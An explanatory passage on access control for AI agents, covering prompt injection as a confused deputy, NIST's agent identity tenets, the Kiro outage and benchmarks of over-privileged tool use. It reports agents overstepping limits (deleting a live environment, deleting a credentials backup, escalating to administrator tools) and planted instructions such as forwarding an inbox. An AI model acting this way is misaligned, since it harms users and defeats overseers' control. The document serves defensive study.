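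An agent that reads untrusted text is easier to confuse than a compiler, because the attacker does not have to be one of its users. The outsider who typed a false maintenance note into the clinic's booking form had no account and never contacted the on-call agent. Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which the agent acts on text from a tool or document with the authority of the person who started the task. Hardy's remedy only partly applies here. The compiler received the file name and the permission to write from the same customer, so the system could tie them together, but the agent gets its permission from Ana and decides what to do based on everything it has read.

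### What each arrangement stops

Three requests to the deployment agent show how the arrangements differ. In the last two, the agent is working on Ana's release when it reads text that an outsider planted.

| Request | Logged in as the user | Own account | On the user's behalf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben asks for a release | refused | allowed | refused |
| Planted text asks for customer records | allowed | refused | refused |
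| Planted text asks for a rollback of version 4.2 | allowed | allowed | allowed |

If the agent logs in as the user, Ben can't use it to exceed his own permissions, because the agent has only those permissions. This is the one advantage of a borrowed login, and it disappears when the agent works for someone with permissions as broad as Ana's. Giving the agent its own account keeps it away from the customer records but lets Ben use it to do things he isn't permitted to do himself. Delegation with the intersection rule prevents both problems by allowing only actions that both the agent and the user are permitted to take.

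None of the three stops the planted rollback, because Ana and the agent are both allowed to roll back and the task includes it in case the release fails. The intersection rule limits the harm, since the outsider can undo version 4.2 but cannot copy records or affect another release. If Ana had left rollback out of the task, the pipeline would have rejected the planted rollback, but the agent could not have dealt with a real failure.

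Surapani and colleagues explain the gap by separating the record of who passed authority to whom from the record of where each piece of text came from and where it may go. A token that names Ana and the agent contains only the first record. To stop the rollback, the system would also need a record showing that the idea came from a stranger's text. The section "Checking each action an agent takes" covers this.

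### NIST's ten design tenets

In February 2026, NIST asked how to handle authority that an agent exercises on someone's behalf, and how to tie an agent's identity to a person's. It received about 650 replies, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026). The replies helped shape ten principles that NIST published on 27 October as *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

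Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) summarizes the principles. Those on identity require each agent to be an accountable principal, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Others require access to be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people to be involved when the stakes are higher. The principles also separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try, and require a tamper-evident record of its actions (see "What an audit log must record and how it is protected").

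NIST expects stopping a confused deputy to require more than identity. It takes four of the tenets together: delegation, least privilege, the separation of policy from the agent's own choices, and deterministic access decisions. Delegation would stop Ben, and least privilege would protect the customer records. The other two matter because planted text can influence a model but not a fixed rule that runs outside the model and returns the same decision for the same request.

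NIST acknowledges that present standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. According to its August post, token exchange and SPIFFE are available now, but Transaction Tokens, a specification for carrying the details of an authorization through a chain of people and agents, is still in development. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, sees a similar gap between the detailed answers that agents expect from identity systems and what companies have installed. Most respondents to NIST want to extend the existing standards, and a minority want to replace them. Extension is more practical for a company such as Ana's, because the company can start issuing tokens with two names before anyone agrees on the rest.

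### The Kiro disruption at AWS

An outage at AWS in December 2025 shows how hard it can be to assign blame when an agent uses an engineer's permissions. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a live system. Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated such tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the engineer's permissions. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval for the change.

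Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. The engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a command typed by hand, and said the disruption affected one service in one region.

Amazon's explanation is plausible, since Kiro could not have deleted the environment without permission to do so. But it is incomplete, because a permission also has to suit the person or agent that holds it. A permission that is tolerable for an engineer, who would probably hesitate before deleting a live environment, may be far too broad for an agent. AWS similarly warns on its own security blog that agents' speed and scale increase the potential for excessive privileges to have unintended consequences.

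Under either account, the intersection rule would have blocked the deletion if Kiro had had its own identity without permission to delete that environment, however broad the engineer's role was. The rule would not have helped if Kiro's own permissions had been just as broad. Outsiders cannot tell whether the engineer would have made the same change without Kiro, so the case is better evidence against inherited permissions than about Kiro's judgement.

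## Checking each action an agent takes

Kiro deleted a live environment, which its permissions allowed. To prevent this kind of action, a company can rely on the agent to choose the least powerful tool that works, or it can put code between the agent and its tools to check every call. Relying on the agent is cheaper, and recent experiments have measured how well agents make that choice.

### Whether agents choose the less powerful tool

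*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 simulated tasks. Each task comes with six tools, any of which can complete it alone. Three are standard tools, and the other three have more power than the task needs. For example, they may use administrator rights, skip an approval step or affect every user instead of one. Two models and then human reviewers checked that the standard tools were sufficient.

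In one task, a user asked for a higher rate limit on a staging service. A small model, Qwen3-4B, passed over the three standard tools and immediately called an administrator override that skips the usual validation.

The first call to each standard tool fails with a temporary error, such as a brief service outage, and a second call succeeds. The powerful tools always work the first time. The agent has five turns. Its choice counts as over-privileged if it calls a powerful tool before trying all three standard ones.

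Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of tasks, with rates ranging from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B. Infrastructure tasks had some of the highest rates, with DeepSeek-v3.2 reaching 46.4%. Most of GPT-5.2's lapses followed errors. It started with a powerful tool in five tasks, but switched to one after trying one standard tool in 13 tasks and after trying two in 35. This is concerning for on-call agents, which mostly work when something is already failing.

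Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't stop it from making over-privileged choices. After such training, Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. A second model improved only slightly. The tasks aren't harmful in themselves, so they don't trigger the refusals the model has learned.

Yang and colleagues also told the agent to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry before escalating. This lowered the rate, but by less once tools had failed. Training lowered it more. They showed models examples of good choices, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded finishing with standard tools and penalised using a powerful one too early. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with almost no loss on tests of general ability. However, the training tasks followed the same design as the test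 tasks, including an error that clears on the second call, so the gain may be smaller on real infrastructure.

### Labelling tools with their privilege

A company that rents its model usually can't retrain it but can edit the descriptions of its tools. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) added a label such as "administer, cost 9/10" to each description and ran the same 544 tasks on eight models. They tested the labels alone, Yang's instruction alone, and both together. The table shows results for the five larger models. "Early escalation" means calling a powerful tool before trying all three standard ones, and "safe completion" means finishing without any powerful tool.

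| | Early escalation: no help | Labels | Instruction | Both | Safe completion: no help | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.5-397B** | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| **DeepSeek-v3.2** | 18.6% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
| **Kimi K2.5** | 18.0% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

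The early-escalation columns overstate how much the labels help. In one task, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. Without labels or the instruction, it tried one standard tool, got an error and called a powerful tool. With labels, it tried all three standard tools, got three errors and then called the same powerful tool, too late to count as early escalation. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool, which worked. Across all tasks, labels cut this model's early escalation by 19.3 percentage points, but later escalation rose by 15.1 points. Even with labels and the instruction, it used a powerful tool at some point in 39.3% of tasks, and Kimi K2.5 did so in 57.0%.

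Parkinson and colleagues also tested a note of the same length that gave each tool's typical response time. The note didn't reduce early escalation on any model, so the improvement came from the information about privilege. On DeepSeek-v3.2 it raised early escalation from 18.6% to 30.7%, which suggests a company can make its agent less careful by editing tool descriptions for some other purpose.

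Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely escalated, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks without help. It usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, which is safe but of little use to a clinic whose booking system is down.

The exact rates depend on the set-up. Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.9% in Yang's experiment and 12.9% in Parkinson's, although the larger models ranked in the same order in both. Parkinson and colleagues ran each condition once, on simulated tools, with labels that perfectly separated the standard tools from the powerful ones. They conclude that labels are easy to add to enforcement but cannot replace it.

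Newer models have similar trouble. *FORTIS* (2026) tests whether an agent picks the least powerful "skill" (a package of instructions and tools) and then stays within the limits set in the skill's document. It covers ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) summarises its finding as substantial over-privilege.

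### Whether agents can tell where a task ends

Agents also overstep when a request leaves its limits unstated. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test in which four coding agents received a casual request to tidy a directory of five files. The request authorized deleting only the two junk files, but three of the agents also deleted a backup of the user's credentials. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested vague requests on five combinations of agent and model, and 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary. When details were missing, the agents mostly guessed instead of failing or stopping.

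*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthBench, a benchmark of 120 command-line tasks. Before work starts on each task, the model lists which files the agent may read, write or run. The researchers then test whether the task can succeed under those permissions and whether an attack can succeed.

Leading models often left out permissions that the task needed while granting others that it didn't, so a company couldn't correct for the errors just by making the models more generous or more cautious. More reasoning time didn't help, and made each model more consistent in its own kind of mistake. Splitting the work into two steps did help. The model first rehearsed the task to list everything it might need, then checked whether the task justified each entry. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that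 had been too strict, and reduced successful attacks on every model tested.

### Putting the decision outside the model

An enforcement point is the code outside the model that allows or refuses each requested action. When the on-call agent's model outputs a tool call, the enforcement point checks the tool's name and arguments against a written policy, then runs the call, refuses it or refers it to a person for a decision. An attacker who manipulates the model still has to get it to produce a call that the policy allows.

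A company can build the enforcement point into the harness, which can check every tool call, or place it in a proxy, a separate program that relays calls. A proxy requires no changes to the agent but can't check tools that the agent runs internally. The database should also have its own access list, because an agent that finds a stray token, as one did at PocketOS, may be able to reach the database without using the harness's tools.

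Command lines are hard to check this way because the argument is free text. If a rule forbids the delete command, the agent can still write a short script that deletes the same files. Restricting what the commands can reach is safer. *Permission Denied* (2026) does this through the operating system, with separate limits on network connections, files and administrator rights. The limits apply to every program in the agent's environment, regardless of how the agent words a command.

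### How Progent writes and updates a policy

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an enforcement point whose policy changes as the agent works. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under certain conditions. A condition can compare an argument with a value, look for it in a list or match it against a text pattern, and a rule can combine several conditions. Progent checks the "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and refuses any call that matches neither. A rule can also specify whether, after a refusal, Progent stops the agent, asks the user, or tells the agent the reason so that it can try something else.

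Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, so a language model drafts them. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The model drafts the first policy from that request and a list of the tools, before the agent has read anything a stranger could have written. This policy allows only a search for Alice's email.

The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The drafting model therefore proposes adding tools for reading email and posting to Slack, and this needs approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the rule so that the agent can post only to that name. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent finishes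 the summary.

The malicious message could also fool the drafting model into proposing a rule that allows the forwarding. Progent guards against this by checking whether each proposed policy is wider than the current one. If A(*P*) is the set of all calls that policy *P* allows, then the new policy *P*′ is a narrowing when

A(*P*′) ⊆ A(*P*)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. Progent automatically applies changes that narrow an agent's permissions. It treats any other change as an expansion, which needs approval.

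Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, to look for a call that the new policy allows and the old one refuses. It can't compare the policies call by call because a text argument can take endless values. Suppose the old policy lets the on-call agent search up to 60 minutes of logs. Raising the limit to 90 minutes is an expansion because it allows a 75-minute search, which the old policy refuses. If the limit drops to 30 minutes instead, the solver finds no such call. The drafting model can't widen the agent's permissions without approval, whatever policy it writes.

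### What Progent's results measure

Shi and colleagues tested Progent mainly on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle banking, Slack messages, travel bookings and office work while an attacker plants instructions in the data they read. GPT-4o served as both the agent and the drafting model.

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, never updated | 2.5% |
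| Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. With handwritten rules, the attack success rate fell to 0%.

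The 1.0% comes from a setting in which Progent accepted every expansion, so the solver's check blocked nothing. Shi and colleagues chose that setting to represent a careless user. The result is therefore evidence that a model can draft good policies for these tasks, but it is little evidence of how well the solver works. When Progent automatically refused every expansion, the solver did help, and fewer attacks succeeded than in any other fully automatic setting.

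The success rate of attacks also depends on the agent's model. Without any defence, only 6.8% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4, and Progent cut this to 0.5%. The tasks are also very different from repairing a database, where the agent often can't know which tool it will need until it has found the fault.

Shi and colleagues list two kinds of attack that Progent can't stop. One uses only calls that the task requires, such as persuading a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options. The other changes what the agent writes to the user without making it call any tool.

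### A policy for the on-call agent

Ana could write this policy, in a simplified version of Progent's rule language, for the on-call agent while version 4.2 is live:

```
allow   search_logs       when service in ["booking", "reminders"] and minutes <= 60
allow   restart_database  when name == "production"
allow   roll_back         when version == "4.1"
forbid  roll_back         when version == "4.0", then ask Ana
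```

After an alert about slow queries, the agent calls `search_logs` with the service "booking" and a 30-minute period. The search runs because no rule forbids it and both conditions of the first rule hold.

The agent finds errors that resemble an old fault and calls `roll_back` with version "3.7". That cell of the access matrix contains only "roll back", so a check on the operation alone could allow the call. The policy denies it because "3.7" matches neither rule for that tool. The harness returns the reason to the agent, which can then request version 4.1. A request for 4.0 would have gone to Ana.

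The agent then decides that the database has frozen and calls `restart_database` with the name "production". This matches the second rule, so the database restarts. In fact, the queries were slow because a new clinic was importing its old appointments. The restart disconnects every clinic and forces the import to begin again, so the slowness lasts longer than if the agent had done nothing.

No attacker was involved, and Ana had approved both the tool and the argument. Requiring an open alert would not have helped, since there was one. Ana could make the agent ask before every restart, but at three in the morning it might have to wait for her to wake up. She could also give it a less disruptive tool that ends one query at a time, and reserve full restarts for cases where that fails. Because no condition on the arguments can distinguish a good diagnosis from a bad one, the best way to prevent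 harm from permitted calls is often to change what the tool can do.

### Tracking where an instruction came from

This policy also allows the planted rollback described earlier, because the third rule permits `roll_back` with version "4.1". Stopping it requires a record of where the text that led to the call came from.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a system that keeps such a record. It uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy applies to everyone and users and agents can't waive it. The company labels each agent, tool and database with security information, such as how sensitive or trustworthy it is. SEAgent then records how information moves between them as a graph and applies its rules to paths through that graph. When a path matches a rule, SEAgent can block the action, ask the user or let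 it proceed. It also follows paths that cross between agents or between conversation rounds.

No attacks succeeded against SEAgent in tests on AgentDojo and a similar benchmark, InjecAgent. Agents completed about as many tasks with SEAgent as without it, whereas IsolateGPT, an earlier system that isolates tools from each other, reduced task success by up to 34%. But Ji and colleagues assume that the tools are trustworthy and that agents overstep only when an attacker prompts them. ToolPrivBench contradicts the second assumption, because its agents chose more power than they needed with no attacker present. SEAgent's results are therefore good evidence about planted instructions, but not about mistakes like the one at PocketOS.

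At the booking company, a rule could block any rollback that follows from text outsiders can write. But the on-call agent has to read such text in error logs to find faults, so if one untrusted line makes everything after it untrusted, the agent can never roll back anything. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe the same problem when a harness condenses a long session into a summary, because one untrusted line can cause the whole summary to be marked as untrusted. They suggest summarising trusted and untrusted text separately, or storing untrusted text under a name that the model can pass to a tool without reading the text.

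Ana could also allow a rollback only when the monitoring system shows that the error rate has risen since the release. The outsider can write a note but can't easily change that measurement. This would stop the planted rollback unless the outsider could also cause enough real errors to raise the rate.

### Rules that exist only in the instructions

Many companies write their limits in an instruction file that the harness adds to the model's input. PocketOS kept its project rules in such a file, and the agent broke them. A limit written this way holds only if the model follows it or code outside the model enforces it.

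Shah and Kathrotia cite an earlier study that extracted the security rules from agents' instruction files and found no matching control in the harness for 84% to 96% of them. That figure counts missing controls, not broken rules, and a model may follow an unenforced rule most of the time. Some rules are also hard to enforce. "Never restart production during clinic hours" is easy to turn into a check, but "write secure code" is not.

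Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness record which control enforces each rule. This record would show Ana which rules depend entirely on the model. Suppose the booking company's file contains three rules for the on-call agent: don't read customer records, don't restart the database twice within an hour, and be careful with backups. The access list enforces the rule on customer records. Nothing enforces the rule on restarts, because the policy above checks each call without counting earlier ones. The rule on backups is too vague to enforce until Ana decides which operations it forbids.

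### Who writes a correct policy?

Enforcement guarantees that the agent follows the policy, but the policy may be wrong. AuthBench suggests that a policy drafted by a model will often omit necessary permissions and grant dangerous ones. Progent's check catches later expansions, but it has nothing to compare the first policy with. If that policy allows too much, every later narrowing starts from those excess permissions.

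A task may have more than one smallest set of permissions that is sufficient for it. For example, the on-call agent could find out what is locking a table by reading either the list of running processes or the log of slow queries. Either permission is enough, and neither includes the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) looked for such ties in the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. It found them for 3.2% of Google tasks and for 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services. The tied sets always allowed different operations.

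A company could break ties by giving each permission a risk level, but broad levels hide large differences. One level on Microsoft's scale includes both a set of permissions that covers 355 operations and another that covers 11. Ana would do better to compare what each option exposes. For example, the slow-query log may contain patients' names, while the process list may not.

The best way to deal with wrong policies is to test them. *Aletheia* (2026) removes, one at a time, the permissions that a rule in a code repository requests, and reruns the task after each removal. If the task still succeeds without a permission, the rule probably didn't need it. This method also finds permissions that an agent uses but could do without, which a count of unused permissions would miss. However, it can fail to show that a permission is needed if the need arises only during a rare fault.

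Another approach derives the policy from the user's request. PAuth, the system in *Beyond OAuth* (2026), determines which operations a task implies and with which values, such as the account number and amount of a payment. If the agent attempts anything else, PAuth alerts the user instead of silently refusing. Surapani and colleagues point out that a request can be ambiguous and a manipulated one may ask for more than the user intended. The method suits payments better than open-ended repairs.

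Ana can combine these methods. Progent supports fixed rules that apply to every task, and a policy drafted by a model can't override what they forbid. She could write a few fixed rules against deleting production data, editing access lists and sending files outside the company, test them thoroughly, and let a model draft the rest. The drafts will contain mistakes, but the fixed rules will still block those three operations.

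### When the policy refuses necessary work

Fine-grained rules block less legitimate work than coarse ones. In the AgentDojo tests, Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a filter that removed whole tools before the agent started. The filter blocked more legitimate work and let through more attacks because it ignored the arguments passed to each tool, so it could only remove a tool completely or leave it available for any purpose. *Permission Denied* proposes measuring the effect of restrictions directly, by running existing coding tests with and without them and comparing the agent's success and expense.

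An agent that is refused an action might well try a more powerful tool or look for another credential. In ToolPrivBench, temporary errors pushed agents towards more powerful tools, and the agent at PocketOS looked for another credential after its own failed, though neither case involved a policy's refusal. The enforcement point will catch an attempt to use a more powerful tool as long as it controls every tool and token the agent can reach.

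The usual advice is that a refusal should give a reason and a way forward. Progent's default message explains why the call was refused and tells the agent to try other tools or arguments. This works when there is a better alternative, but without one the agent may waste time on substitutes during an outage, so the message should tell it to stop and ask instead.

If the agent needs more access, somebody has to grant it quickly. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo expanded access, which suggests that a person could review those updates without much effort. The share would probably be higher for an on-call agent, which starts without knowing the cause of the fault. The section "Temporary access, human approval and emergency access" covers how carefully people review such requests.

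### Permitted reads that add up to a disclosure

Checking each call separately can miss harm that comes from a combination of permitted calls. The on-call agent may read the production database, except for the customer-records table, and may search the reminder service's log. Suppose the appointments table gives each appointment's number, clinic and treatment code, and the log gives the appointment number and the telephone number that received the reminder. The agent could then use the appointment numbers to link telephone numbers to treatments without reading the customer-records table.

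While investigating missing reminders, the agent uses appointment numbers to match telephone numbers with treatments. It then posts a summary in the company chat that lists each telephone number with its treatment. Everybody in the company can see what treatment each number's owner is having. The agent never accessed the customer-records table, and nobody had approved the disclosure.

The usual remedy is to label the data. Shah and Kathrotia describe systems that label each piece of data with its sensitivity, carry the label into whatever the agent writes, and check it before anything leaves. A simple version gives combined data the higher of the two original labels. That isn't enough here, because a treatment code without a name and a telephone number without a treatment may both be labeled low. Ana would need a specific rule that treats the pair as a patient record. She would have to think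 of the pair in advance, and an engineering database contains a very large number of pairs.

She can instead reduce what each read returns. The on-call agent can investigate missing reminders without full telephone numbers, so the tool that searches the reminder log could show only the last two digits. The agent could then no longer link a treatment to a full number, even if nobody had foreseen that combination. This works only for details that the agent doesn't need. If a fault affects only numbers with a certain foreign prefix, the agent has to see the prefix.

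Splitting the access between two agents doesn't solve the problem. Ji and colleagues cite an attack on Android phones in which an app that could read a user's email credentials passed them to another app that could use the internet. Similarly, if the on-call agent read the appointments and another agent read the reminder log, one message between them would complete the list. An enforcement point that examines each agent separately would not detect this, so SEAgent's graph includes the messages between agents.

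## Temporary access, human approval and emergency access

The on-call agent will sometimes need a permission it doesn't have. For example, it can read and restart the production database but can't end an individual query, and a query may lock the appointments table at three in the morning. Ana could permanently add the missing permission to the agent's row, giving it standing access, which a principal holds even when it isn't using it. Or she could arrange temporary access, which ends automatically after a fixed period.

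Temporary access protects against misuse of a permission when nobody needs it. Once access expires, a stolen token no longer works, and a destructive command that an engineer types into the wrong window fails. Approval by a second person protects against one person's mistake or malice and against the theft of one account. It applies separation of privilege, described earlier, to individual requests.

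*Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in a book by Google engineers, defines emergency access, or "break-glass", as a mechanism that bypasses the authorization system completely. It protects against a failure of the access controls themselves, such as a bad update that locks out everyone, including the people who could repair it. Google also uses the term for urgent access that still goes through the authorization system and needs approval. An agent could have this second kind of access without being able to bypass the system.

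### A temporary grant, step by step

For the locked table, a grant could work as follows:

1. **Request.** The agent's harness asks for permission to end queries on the production database for 30 minutes, and gives the alert's number as the purpose. Software can check that the alert is open and concerns this database, which it could not do reliably with a reason in free text.
2. **Decision.** A rule outside the model approves the request if it stays within limits Ana has set. Any other request goes to Ana.
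3. **Credential.** The authorization server issues a token for this operation, this database and this half-hour (by token exchange, if the agent is working for a person). Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the network company Cloudflare, also ties the token to a secret key that the harness holds.
4. **Use.** The agent ends the query, and the database checks the token first.
5. **Expiry.** After 30 minutes the database refuses the token. In Silverlock's design the harness can renew a credential, but never beyond the maximum lifetime of the task.
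6. **Record.** The audit log receives the request, its purpose, the decision, each action and the time of expiry.

Google runs a similar system for its own staff, according to an account it last updated in June 2024. Engineers are "eligible" for a powerful role but have none of its permissions until a colleague approves a request, and the access typically lasts less than a day. NIST notes that such access is still far from universal.

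Expiry doesn't undo what the agent did during the grant. If the agent uses its half-hour to create a second account or copy a table, the account and the copy remain after the token expires. A temporary grant should therefore exclude creating credentials and editing access lists unless that is the task.

### What a shorter window gains

Suppose an agent needs a permission for three half-hour periods a week. If the permission is granted only for those periods, it is active for 1.5 of the week's 168 hours. An attacker who uses the agent's account at a random moment then has a 0.9% chance of finding the permission active, compared with 100% if the grant were permanent.

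However, agents make mistakes while they are working, which is when the grant is open. They are also exposed to planted text then, because the on-call agent reads the error log during an incident. Temporary access therefore sharply reduces *p*, the chance of misuse in the earlier formula, for stolen credentials but hardly reduces it for the agent's own errors.

Temporary access doesn't reduce *D*, the damage. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, and 1.5 hours is long enough for 600 such deletions. Cutting each grant to five minutes would still leave time for 100 a week. To reduce the damage, the company has to narrow what the credential permits or make the action reversible, as Railway did by delaying deletions. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) narrows permissions furthest, by tying each credential to a signed description of one action and letting the agent use it once. The agent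 could then end the query that holds the lock and do nothing else. This only works if the agent can name the action before it receives the credential, and it doesn't help if the agent has picked the wrong query.

### When approval works

A second person can judge a request only if it shows what will happen. Barrett and colleagues therefore prefer approving narrow commands to approving membership of a powerful group, which reveals little about what the member will do. The approver must also be free to refuse. An engineer may not feel able to turn down a manager standing at their desk, so they suggest letting approvers refer doubtful requests to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of the approvals.

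Approval requests can also be too frequent. In its August 2026 post, NIST compares agents that ask too often to a known attack on logins, in which an intruder sends a user repeated confirmation requests until the user accepts one. Users who are asked repeatedly learn to click "allow" just to keep the work moving. The click then no longer shows that an accountable person agreed to the action, which was the reason for asking.

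Anthropic's figures for Claude Code fit this argument. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97% and says developers face "dozens or hundreds" of these decisions a day. A high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work and Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

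A classifier, a separate model that reviews each command, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to explain why the classifier would replace prompts by default. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so engineers on a live system may be more careful. The fall during sessions is stronger evidence, although people who click quickly may be more likely to reach 50 prompts.

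Some users turn off approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

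### The price of reading

If Ana gets 200 prompts a day and spends ten seconds on each, she spends 33 minutes a day on them. Ten seconds is probably too little. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user had told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copied raw invoice rows into a file and then asked to send the file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all looked fine.

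Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt. The last column applies the median time to Ana's 200 prompts.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Time for 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Short description** | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 54 min |
| **Exact arguments added** | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 78 min |
| **User's restriction and full history added** | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 129 min |
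| **Same facts, arranged around the consequence** | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 111 min |

More information helped, but it took time and made people refuse slightly more legitimate requests. The last prompt may be no better than the one before it, because the range of plausible differences includes zero. Even with the best prompt, Ana would spend nearly two hours a day on requests and might still approve a quarter of the unsafe ones. She might also be less alert than the volunteers, because few real requests are unsafe, whereas half of theirs were. If she spent her original 33 minutes on ten requests instead, she would have more than three minutes for each.

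A colleague's review can also weaken over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code in public repositories. Approvals rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approvals of human-written code in the same repositories did not rise. The agents may have improved during those seven months, which would justify some of the extra approvals. Yu and colleagues think habit explains the pattern better, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They suggest rotating reviewers, which a company of Ana's size can hardly do.

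### Approving a plan in advance

NIST's alternative to constant prompts is a "flight plan" that a person approves before the agent starts. For a slow database, the on-call agent's plan might be to search the last hour of logs, list the running queries, end any query that has blocked others for more than five minutes, and report back. Once Ana approves it, the enforcement point allows those actions without asking her and stops everything else. Without enforcement, the plan would be a written instruction that the agent could ignore, like the project rules at PocketOS.

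People seem to read plans. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some users probably reject plans they consider safe because they want better ones, so the 39% rate doesn't measure how much harm these rejections prevent.

Silverlock moves the decision even earlier. Someone approves a template for a type of task once, and each run receives the template's permissions or fewer. A risky action within the template can still require a person's approval, but nobody can add permissions to a task that is already running. If the agent needs more, someone has to approve a new task, which starts in a fresh environment. This suits a nightly report better than an outage, where Ana would have to approve a new task just as the agent found the fault.

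Deciding permissions in advance helps only if people actually make the decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, while another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as deleting something or spending money.

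The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group using them blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach. That group had chosen "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, then approved 67% of the overreaching actions it was asked about, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. So fewer prompts did not make people more careful. Yan's rules covered broad categories, whereas a flight plan covers one task, so the result may not carry over. It still suggests that Ana should write her plans so that most actions need no further answer from her.

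For the remaining requests, the approver needs to know whether she could reverse the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends showing this in the approval prompt. It also warns against treating repeated clicks on "allow" as a sign that she wants the decision automated, because they may only reflect fatigue.

### How Google keeps people and programs out of production

In their talk *Zero Touch Prod*, Google engineers Czapiński and Wolafka (2019) describe an engineer who wants to shut down a service in a group of machines that no users depend on. If the engineer mistypes the group's name, pastes the wrong text or uses the wrong terminal window, the service shuts down for real users instead. Approving the engineer's login wouldn't prevent this, because the engineer is supposed to be logged in.

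Under Google's approach, every change to production comes from automation, passes a software check first, or goes through an emergency mechanism that keeps records. In a case study, Google estimates that this could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages it evaluated. A central part of the approach is a safe proxy between the client and the production system. To stop a service, an engineer types the usual command with the proxy's address in front. The proxy records the request, checks that the engineer belongs to the right group, and waits for someone from a second group to approve. Then it runs the command and returns the output. Except in an emergency, the servers reject administrative commands from anywhere else.

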